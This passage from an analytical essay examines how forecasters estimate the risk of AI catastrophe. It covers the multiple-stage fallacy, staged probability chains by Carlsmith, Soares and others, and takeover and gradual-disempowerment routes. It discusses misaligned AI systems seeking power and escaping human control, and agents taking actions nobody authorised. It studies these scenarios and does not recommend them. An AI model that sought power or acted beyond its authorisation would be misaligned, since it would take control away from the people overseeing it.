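| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

The forecaster who updates initially gives the candidate an 11% chance of passing every stage, seven times the chance given by the forecaster who leaves each stage at 50%. After four successes, the candidate is about 86% likely to be strong and has a 72% chance of passing the last two stages.

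The correction is this large only because one hidden fact, the candidate's strength, affects every stage. If the stages were independent, like rolls of a fair die, a forecaster could learn nothing about later stages from earlier successes, and the flat figures would be right. So anyone who accuses a forecaster of failing to update should be able to say what the stages have in common.

### Avoiding probabilities near 1

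A forecaster can also go wrong by avoiding high probabilities. If an event is 80% likely and is split into ten equally likely stages that must all happen, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 97.8%. A forecaster who thinks it immodest to go above 90% for anything will give the event at most 35%, which is 45 percentage points too low. With three stages instead of ten, the same forecaster could get as high as 73%, which is 7 points too low.

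People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to setting the probability of each stage too low. Arbital notes that when prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the Republican nomination in late March 2016, this must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without a market price to cite, anyone who proposed those two figures might have been told how often people are wrong when they are 90% sure. A sceptic who wants a low final probability also has a reason to keep adding stages.

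A forecaster still needs evidence to write 97.8%. People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which they judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts because the details make it vivid. Listing the stages and multiplying their probabilities is a good remedy for that.

### Treating optional stages as required

The product gives the probability that every listed stage happens. If the event can happen without one of them, its probability is higher than the product. For example, Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. Dropping a stage with a 50% chance doubles the product, here from 1.6% to 3.1%. A forecaster can allow for such cases by adding the probability that the event happens even though some stage fails, as the law of total probability requires.

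The effect of including catastrophes in which a premise is false depends on the argument. Carlsmith's estimate would probably rise less than the complaint suggests, because almost any catastrophe of the kind he describes would make most of his premises true. If AI systems permanently take power from humanity, they must have been possible to build, and they will have done a trillion dollars of damage in the process. The main exceptions are catastrophes in which Incentives or Alignment Difficulty is false, and on Carlsmith's guess about their share of the risk, including them would at most double his 5%. Errors in the conditional probabilities could change the estimate more. If his two least probable premises each had a probability of 70% instead of 40%, the product would be about 16% even without those exceptions.

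### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied to the charges one at a time.

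He pointed out that his figures were conditional, as stated in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly. For instance, he gave a low probability to the worry that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan brains would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. The only serious alternative route he could see was physical revival of the frozen body, which he put below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

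He accepted part of the criticism. He later corrected an early version of his list, which had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He also agreed that imagining several surprises in a row and taking them all in is very hard, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

Kaufman argues more broadly that two examples cannot show whether a method usually helps or hurts. Yudkowsky picked both because he thought they had gone wrong, and nobody yet knows whether the one about cryonics did. As an example of the method helping, Kaufman points to businesses, which routinely estimate what share of people will buy something by estimating the share who continue at each step. He says this works much better than guessing the overall figure. The example is fair, but a business can usually count how many people got past each step last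 month. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such counts, so their conditional probabilities are all judgements, as Silver's were.

### Soares's figures against Carlsmith's

Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares made this charge directly against Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He praises the report but thinks its 5% estimate is much too low. For the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, he gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He also gives quick estimates for the six premises, rounded to the nearest 5%, so a figure of 100% need not mean certainty.

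| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 90% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% |

As Soares had predicted, his total was lower with six premises (69%) than with three (77%). He takes the drop as a sign that he had not fully avoided the fallacy, and says his real estimate is higher than either number.

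Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at each stage. With n stages, the overall probability then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the number of stages more than any fact about AI.

Carlsmith's figures don't fit this explanation very well. If his estimates for every premise had drifted to around 50%, going from six premises to three would have raised his total about eightfold. The total stayed at about 5% because he gave the last two premises of the short version 35% and 20%. He may have chosen those figures to agree with his longer calculation, in which case the match is not an independent check.

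In the table, Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and their estimates for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment together account for a factor of more than five. Soares's reasons on these two premises concern how AI will develop and how people will respond, not arithmetic. He expects developers to feel forced to deploy systems that look plainly dangerous, for example because a rival state has already deployed a stolen copy. He thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there may be no smaller disaster to learn from. He also doubts that people would learn from one, since in his view the coronavirus pandemic did not make the world take biological risks seriously.

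Carlsmith expects years of useful safety work on systems that are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet able to take over. If a rogue system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he thinks the backlash might well include research bans and intense international coordination. But he was sympathetic to the idea that few systems would stop at a trillion dollars of damage, and was considering revising his figures to tie that damage more closely to a complete loss of human control. This revision would correct a failure to update on a particular pair of premises for a stated reason, which gives readers much more to assess than the general charge of failing to update.

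### Which side gets the chain

Carlsmith's appendix gives both a "negative" version of the argument, which lists what has to go wrong, and a "positive" one, which lists what might go right. Soares objects that the positive version is no safeguard, because in it humanity survives if any one of the hopeful claims is true. A forecaster whose estimates drift towards 50% will therefore get a survival probability near 63 in 64 with six claims, or 7 in 8 with three. The 95% chance of survival and the 5% chance of catastrophe come from the same calculation. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version to deal with a different bias, the feeling that it is more virtuous to be sceptical and so to give any claim a low probability.

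Soares suggests also writing survival as a chain. In his example, to be alive in 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be modest might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares doesn't endorse these figures, but uses them to show that the same modest habits lead to pessimism when survival is the outcome divided into stages.

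Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he pointed out that people might survive without all three, for instance if timelines are short but alignment is very easy. So the objection about optional stages applies here at least as strongly as it does to his own premises, and each chain gives only a minimum for its own outcome. Together, Carlsmith's 5.1% and the modest forecaster's 22.5% leave more than 70% of the probability unassigned and are consistent with any risk of catastrophe from 5.1% to 77.5%.

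Carlsmith would still split arguments into stages. He thinks an argument has a certain amount of "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should bring out without exaggerating. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day a person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. The prediction requires several unlikely events, and a forecaster who didn't consider them separately would miss most of the reason to doubt it. In the AI case, Carlsmith thinks reasonable people can be uncertain about three separate claims: that the systems will arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that humanity will fail to solve it. He doesn't think three premises are artificially many.

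When stages share a common factor, he recommends making that factor a premise. In Trump's case, the premise might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggests a sudden, concentrated jump in capability, a generally incompetent response from the world, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment is itself connected with how soon the systems arrive. But a reader who saw two of Yudkowsky's predictions come true would have some reason to trust his next one, even if the three events had no common cause. Conditional probabilities should reflect that connection too.

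### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The same dispute arose again when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He disagreed with the book's near-certainty and estimated the risk from misaligned AI in five stages, each a chance to avoid catastrophe.

| How humanity might avoid catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe still ahead |
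|---|---|---|
| nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| a near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| the systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring. He calls it insane that the odds are even one in fifty, and wants the world to do much more to prevent a catastrophe.

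Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that the estimate makes all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this charge. He accepted that false modesty over enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, but said he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also rejected the comparison with Silver, arguing that a candidate who has won three stages will very likely win the rest, whereas AI systems could be misaligned, with no warning beforehand, and still not kill everyone.

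Harms concedes that Bentham's Bulldog avoids the most obvious mistakes. He objects to the advice to take "the outside view on each step", which means judging each stage from general experience without going into its details. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in every one of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 guesses a 99% chance of survival for that year and for each of the others. Together, these guesses imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms finds that conclusion plausible but intends this as an absurd way to reach it. It is a good example of how a vague default, repeated many times, can produce alarm as easily as comfort.

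Whether Bentham's Bulldog updated enough is hardest to judge at the third stage. He gives better alignment methods a 70% chance of success, the same figure he gave ordinary training. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than he expected, which should lower his estimate for the next method. Harms first took the second stage to be about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers reward a system for responses that people rate highly. He later confirmed with Bentham's Bulldog that "RLHF" stood for present-day methods in general. Many of the obvious remedies have therefore already failed by the time the third stage begins, leaving fewer to try.

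If ordinary training has failed, better methods might have a 40% chance of success instead of 70%. The chance of a successful shutdown might also be 40%, because a world that has already failed twice to align AI is probably not careful. With these numbers, the total becomes 7.8%, three times the original. They are guesses, but they keep Bentham's Bulldog's optimism about ordinary training and change only his estimates of what happens if it fails.

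Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages omit. People could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system could threaten everyone even if most systems are aligned, or humans could gradually lose control through competition. The 2.6% omits misuse because it covers only misalignment, and Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8%. The other two routes bear more directly on the estimate, because his second stage assumes that humanity is safe if the large majority of systems are aligned. Harms gives no probabilities for them, so his objection shows that 2.6% is too low as a total for AI catastrophe, but not by how much.

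The first stage of the estimate is the chance that someone builds superintelligence. The book's title claims only that everyone will die if anyone does, so the chance that nobody builds it is no evidence against the claim. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 2.9% risk if somebody builds it. This is close to his total estimate because he is 90% sure that someone eventually will, but a critic who put that chance at 10% could report a low total risk while agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares about everything else.

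### Checking a staged estimate

A reader can work backwards from the opposing view. For a total of 50%, Carlsmith's six premises would need to average about 89% each, and Bentham's Bulldog's five stages about 87%. (These are geometric averages, so giving every step that figure would produce the same total.) A forecaster who would refuse on principle to give probabilities that high has, by using this format, ruled out the opposing view before considering any evidence. The low total deserves more weight if the forecaster would accept such probabilities on other subjects and has reasons against them here.

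It also helps to merge some stages and estimate again, preferably without looking at the earlier answer. If the long and short chains describe the same event, the chain rule requires their totals to match. Soares's two totals differed by eight points. A much larger gap would mean that the forecaster hasn't yet settled on a probability.

The later stages need the most attention. For each one, the forecaster should describe the world in which all the earlier stages have happened, including the most likely reason they did, and only then choose a probability. If that probability is the same as it would have been without the earlier stages, the forecaster should explain why the stages are unrelated. A critic who thinks the probability is too low should name the common cause and say how much it would raise the probability.

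A catastrophe might still happen if one of the premises is false, and multiplying their probabilities leaves out that risk. Carlsmith named two of his own premises that might fail in this way and gave a rough upper limit on the risk left out. An estimate that makes no such allowance is a minimum, so it isn't comparable to someone else's estimate of the total risk.

The forecaster can also write out the opposite outcome as a chain of premises and estimate its probability by the same standards. If the two products add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is too high. If they add up to much less, most of the probability belongs to cases that neither chain describes, and the forecaster has to consider those cases directly before giving a single number.

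## Several routes to the same catastrophe

Soares's three-condition chain for survival was only an illustration. He published a much longer one that he does endorse, at least as a rough model, under his forum name in So8res (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept asking him how he could be so sure that humanity would hit a target as narrow as its own destruction, and he replied that survival is the narrow target. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%.

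He calls the argument disjunctive because any one of many failures could be enough for ruin. If he is right, ruling out one of them does very little to refute the argument.

### What has to go right

Some of Soares's requirements concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, and it must work with a system limited enough for people to align. A leading developer must know of this plan, accept it and have time to carry it out. Soares thinks this very likely requires either one developer to be several years ahead, or all the developers able to build AGI to be cautious and friendly towards each other. Governments must also avoid blunders that would stop the attempt.

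Other requirements are technical. Alignment researchers have to play a central part in building the system, notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on these problems productively. They have to do much of this before an AGI exists to study, unless the world can avoid deploying a misaligned one in the meantime. The rest concern the organisation that builds AGI first. Its staff have to care about alignment in the right way and recognise danger signs, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Success also requires that nobody leaks the technology or leaves to build it elsewhere.

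Soares doesn't give separate probabilities for the roughly fifteen items. If each has an 80% chance of going right and they are independent, humanity has a 3.5% chance of survival. Proving that one item is certain to go right raises this only to 4.4%.

Soares knows that the items are not independent. He has warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he acknowledges that a long list of conditions for survival invites the same mistake in reverse. He thinks the items are correlated mainly because they depend on how competent humanity is, so a world that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. His probability of survival therefore can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he adds.

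For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves highly competent, in which case each item has a 98% chance of going right. Otherwise each has a 78% chance. The average for each item is still 80%, but the chance of survival is now 9.6%, instead of 3.5% if the items were independent. With thirty items instead of fifteen, the chance of survival is about 0.1% if they are independent and 5.5% if they all depend on humanity's competence in this way.

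Soares's argument therefore depends heavily on a single judgement, that humanity is not about to become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He says his whole case would collapse if it were. He bases this judgement mostly on the American response to COVID-19, in which, as he tells it, the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. That is a fair example of a government doing badly, but it is weak evidence for a prediction about every government and company that will matter to AI.

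Soares also admits that some items can substitute for others, so not all of them are strictly required. Good enough technical solutions might make good teamwork or global coordination unnecessary, and humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to emulate human brains on computers first.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, similarly objected to its focus on how a catastrophe might happen. He would instead ask how the world could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, much as good board game players look for positions from which they can expect to win. One such position might be a world where the main developers have agreed to slow down, use safer AI systems to police dangerous ones and do a great deal of alignment research.

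Lifland accepts that both questions should in principle lead to the same answer. But he thinks Carlsmith's question encourages readers to imagine one dangerous system, or one group of them, and to forget how many developers there may be. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a catastrophic system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Carlsmith's premises allow for this because they are about whether *some* deployed systems seek power, so the problem is only that readers may overlook it.

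Carlsmith agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought asking about good outcomes in general was too broad, because it would bring in misuse, disappointing but not catastrophic futures, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one could ask which states are stable without asking which are ideal. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. Refuting one of Carlsmith's premises would therefore remove most, but not all, of the risk Lifland sees.

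### Four chances to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make survival look easier, because any one of their four stories is enough. They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. They then argue that the holes in each slice are large.

In the first story, AI progress plateaus because the science proves too hard. The authors answer that AI systems may learn to improve AI systems, and that even millions of human-level systems could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons. Some sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human data to train them on. The authors think these objections matter more for the next few decades than for the thousands of years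 their argument covers.

In the second story, humanity bans the research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that there is no global agreement that AI is an existential threat, that companies and governments have a lot to gain from AI, and that anyone who stops alone leaves rivals to create the risk. An accident might change people's minds, as the Hindenburg disaster did about airships. But car crashes kill over a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars, and none of the paper's encouraging examples has held back a technology for a thousand years.

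The third story, alignment, requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity. A system interested only in obscure mathematics would meet this requirement. The paper still predicts conflict over resources and control, much as instrumental convergence would suggest. If a system ignored humanity and flew off into space, its developers would resume work on one they could use.

The fourth is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small yearly risks accumulate, as in Harms's example. The authors expect the risk to persist because developers would use any gain in safety to build something more powerful. That is plausible for companies in a race, but it is hard to know whether it will still be true in the year 3000.

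Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns of the table show each story's chance of success.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
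| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. In the preprint, the authors mistakenly apply the larger factor to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three. The authors consider the strong optimist's figures inappropriate given the challenges they have raised, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%.

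This argument is much easier for a critic to weaken than Soares's. If the moderate optimist became 95% sure that alignment would succeed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 0.6%, even if the other three stories stayed the same. Yet the two arguments are compatible, because each survival story has its own requirements. Most of Soares's items are things that have to go right for people to build an aligned AGI and use it well. If any of them goes wrong, humanity may fail at that, but it could still survive through a lasting ban. Destruction therefore requires every survival story to fail, but each story can fail in several ways, so the overall case is partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive.

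### When safeguards fail together

Cappelen and his co-authors say early on that the challenges to their stories are "structurally independent", but later allow that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. The fallible tools that make oversight difficult also make alignment difficult, and a system in conflict with humanity is harder to oversee. Their formula can account for this because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. But the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance of success, the same as alignment. If alignment's failure reduced the chance of successful oversight to 25%, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%.

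Overlap can matter far more when there are many safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where safety requires only one to work. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed alignment techniques to see which conditions would defeat several of them at once. One such condition is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system. Another is a sudden jump in capability beyond the level at which a technique works. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ notably. The comparison is theoretical, so it can't establish how often the techniques would fail together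 in practice. But a sceptic who relies on having many safeguards still needs to answer the claim that they share weaknesses.

### When routes to catastrophe share an assumption

Proponents who rely on many routes to catastrophe need to answer the same question. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 27%, a little less than the sum of 30%, because more than one may happen. If a critic refutes one route, the other two still leave a risk of 19%.

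Now suppose that all three routes depend on the same assumption, for instance that AI systems will become far more capable than people. The assumption has a 25% chance of being true, and if it is true, each route has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route therefore still has a 10% chance overall, and someone who examined the routes one at a time would notice no difference. The table compares the two cases.

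| What the critic does | Risk with independent routes | Risk with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 19.6% |
| Refutes one route | 19% | 16% |
| Refutes two routes | 10% | 10% |
| Halves the probability of the shared assumption | – | 9.8% |
| Refutes the shared assumption | – | 0% |

Halving the probability of the shared assumption lowers the probability of catastrophe slightly more than completely refuting two of the three routes. A shared assumption is therefore a good target for critics, even if it isn't the least likely step in any route. Proponents may have stopped mentioning it because they all accept it.

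The 16% figure depends on the critic's objection applying only to the route it refutes. If people learn that this route will not happen but not why, they also have some evidence against the assumption the routes share. The probability of that assumption then falls from 25% to about 17%, and the total risk falls to about 11%. A proponent who answers every failed prediction by pointing to the remaining routes, without becoming less confident in the shared assumption, makes the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver, but in the opposite direction.

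Dependence therefore makes safeguards less reliable as a set, but routes to catastrophe less threatening as a set, than they appear. Someone who notices only one of these effects will get a biased answer.

### What Soares's list takes for granted

Commenters on Soares's post found assumptions he hadn't listed. One of them, titotal, objected that he treats an early rogue AI as nearly certain to defeat humanity but never states this as a premise. The same commenter also pointed out that AI systems might do things people don't want without causing extinction. Another commenter, RAB, said the model leaves out other ways things could go well. AGI might be further away than Soares's colleagues at MIRI think, progress might be very slow, or an early accident might lead to a huge effort to prevent worse ones.

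These objections affect more than one item on the list. Leaking the technology to a second company leads to ruin only if that company builds a misaligned system that can overpower everyone else. The same is true if managers mistake a fake solution for a real one. Each failure needs its own explanation of how it would lead to disaster, and most of those explanations rely on the premise titotal identified. If a rogue AGI had a 60% chance of defeating humanity, and every failure on the list led to ruin through such a system, the risk could not exceed 60%, however long the list was.

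Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise in reply. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, so machines that people deliberately optimise for it should be able to do much better. He cited the board game Go, where a professional last beat the best AI system only about a year after an AI system first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of practice against itself. He acknowledged that this doesn't prove the same will happen in science, where researchers have to learn from the physical world, but called it a strong hint.

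This is a reason to expect AI systems to outdo people at science, and such a system would be dangerous. But it doesn't show that one of them would almost certainly defeat the rest of the world, which could have AI systems of its own. On early accidents, Soares's post had already pointed to the pandemic response, which again relies on his judgement about humanity's competence. The argument is disjunctive in the routes it lists, but the assumptions behind them must all be true together.

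### Catastrophe without power-seeking AI

Some routes don't assume that AI systems will seek power, which is one of the most disputed premises. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves step by step and no system plots against anyone. They also think this could happen while each system follows its instructions.

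Their argument starts from the claim that societies serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments depend on taxes from workers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. If AI systems can do all these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in them will lose out to those that don't. People would then lose their incomes and much of their ability to object.

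One reply is that people would notice and use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. They cite a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to satisfy taxpayers. But those states still rely on human officials and soldiers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has seen a society that does not need its people, so the evidence for this part of the argument is indirect.

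*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes another route, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis and compares it to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which an AI catastrophe is an abrupt event of enormous scale, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

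She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can no longer cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies worldwide. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread widely, but economies recovered from the pandemic, and interconnection doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.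 Her account makes a stronger case for a global disaster than for an existential one, and she mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis that claims only catastrophic risk.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both routes depend on the implausible assumption that society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with every feedback making matters worse. People usually interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise for or against it, and he expects them to do the same with AI. Their reactions could slow its spread, reverse it or send countries in different directions.

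Jedlička overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length, arguing that automation would weaken it. But Jedlička is right that both accounts depend on resistance failing, and that neither shows it would. He doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe, since he thinks conflict over AI may itself cause some of the worst disruption, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

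### The same conclusion or another one

The next table shows what each route needs. "Takeover" stands for Carlsmith's version, in which misaligned systems seek power.

| Assumption | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems outperform people | at some tasks that bring power | at almost everything | not needed |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways | needed | not needed | not needed |
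| People fail to correct the problem in time | needed | needed | needed |
| The loss is permanent | needed | needed | needed |

If Thorstad is right that the leading defences of strong instrumental convergence fail, his objection weakens the case for takeover but not for the other two routes. A lasting technical plateau would block takeover and gradual disempowerment, but perhaps not an accumulative collapse, which doesn't require especially powerful AI. Evidence that people correct such problems in time would count against all three, though how much it counted against each would depend on what kinds of correction people are good at. For example, a government that could shut down a rogue system within hours might still do nothing for decades about companies replacing their staff with AI.

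The two additional routes support the original conclusion only if it is stated broadly enough to cover any existential catastrophe caused by AI. They add nothing to the probability of one caused by misaligned, power-seeking AI. These routes can even become more likely if a premise of the takeover argument is false. For example, if alignment turns out to be easy, companies and governments will have less reason to keep people in charge, and gradual disempowerment could happen sooner.

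The word "catastrophe" can also cover different outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of disempowerment, in which people are well off but have almost no say in what the economy produces or how the state acts. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential, but it could still count as survival on the definition that Cappelen and his co-authors use. Adding its probability to the probability of extinction gives a total for "existential catastrophe" on the broader definition, but many people would take that figure as the chance that everyone dies.

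The routes also call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks need central control of the most advanced systems, while accumulative ones need many regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. This matters if someone defends alignment research as the way to prevent extinction and a critic refutes the premise about power-seeking. Pointing to gradual disempowerment may then keep the estimated danger from AI high, but it doesn't restore the argument for the research.

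## Objections to each premise and what survives them

Carlsmith's six-premise argument is still the main case for worrying that misaligned AI systems could take power, and critics have an answer to each premise. A successful objection may remove the risk, reduce it, delay it, or leave another way for it to arise.

### Possibility

The first premise requires AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring it. Some critics think machine learning will never produce them. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and her co-authors claimed to have proved that no practical method of learning from data can achieve human-like intelligence. Their core argument, as Gyges retells it in *Counting Arguments and AI*, is that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, too many for a learning system to do better than chance. Gyges replies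 that the same reasoning would rule out a phone's autocorrect, which works because it doesn't check every possibility. Almost all possible sentences in a conversation are nonsense, and the sensible ones resemble one another.

Experience also counts against the supposed proof. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues, who reject the case for doom, pointed out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in the training data. A critic can still say that conversation is very different from military strategy or original science, but counting possible conversations doesn't show that.

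A more modest objection concerns how far AI will exceed human ability. Bales and colleagues describe David Chalmers's argument that human-level AI will arrive, followed soon by AI above the level of most humans, and soon after that by AI far above that level. The last step assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers considers the possibility of diminishing returns, and Thorstad has argued elsewhere that Chalmers gives the assumption too little support. Bales and colleagues add that "proportionately" makes sense only if we can multiply amounts of intelligence, and we may only be able to rank them. They think neither side has made a fully convincing case.

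Carlsmith's premise doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement, because his systems only have to be better than the best people at the relevant tasks. An objection to rapid self-improvement therefore doesn't refute the premise, though slower progress would give people more time. If nobody could ever build such systems, there would be no risk of a takeover. A barrier that lasted until 2080 would make the premise false, since Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, but would only postpone the danger.

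### Incentives

Grace suspects that people will mostly want AI systems that are less goal-directed than the agents in these arguments. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy, but it wouldn't look for new ways to get houses tidied, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. A utility maximiser, at the other extreme, always does whatever best achieves its goal. If told to keep a room at 68 degrees, it might buy research, influence its owner's culture and build a mining empire.

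If maximisers are as destructive as proponents say, they will also go wrong in smaller ways that cost their owners money. Grace therefore expects the market to favour systems that have some agency but stop short of maximising. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Employers also have reason to avoid a system whose values they cannot check. For a large one-off task, such as a piece of advanced science, a person with good software might do nearly as well as an agent.

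Bales and colleagues summarize Carlsmith's answer, which is that systems with goals are very useful for complex work in the real world. Developers may build them on purpose, and training a system to do such work may produce goals even if nobody intends it. Eric Drexler disagrees, and thinks advanced AI without goals is both possible and desirable. Grace herself lists some advantages of agents, such as being able to take the purpose of the whole task into account, while a tool handles only its own part. One of her commenters added that if AI is better than people, two AI systems working together should outperform a person working with an AI system.

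Some proponents also expect AI systems to become more like maximisers over time, because others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards maximising but doubts that it reliably produces maximisers. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value those two equally, its preferences are still circular. She admits that such a change is probably rarer than one that helps.

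Events have settled part of this dispute by showing that there is demand for agents. In January 2024 Bales and colleagues could already point to Auto-GPT, which gave a chatbot internet access and other means of acting. By 2026 developers were running agents with enough independence to take actions nobody had authorised. It is still unclear whether there is demand for anything close to a maximiser, but Carlsmith's premise requires only systems that plan and understand power, and Grace's middle level may be enough for that.

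If Grace were completely right and the economy ran on tools, the risk would be lower but not zero. Somebody might still build a dangerous agent out of curiosity, as Carlsmith allows. Tools can replace workers and officials just as well as agents can, so gradual disempowerment would still be possible.

### Alignment Difficulty

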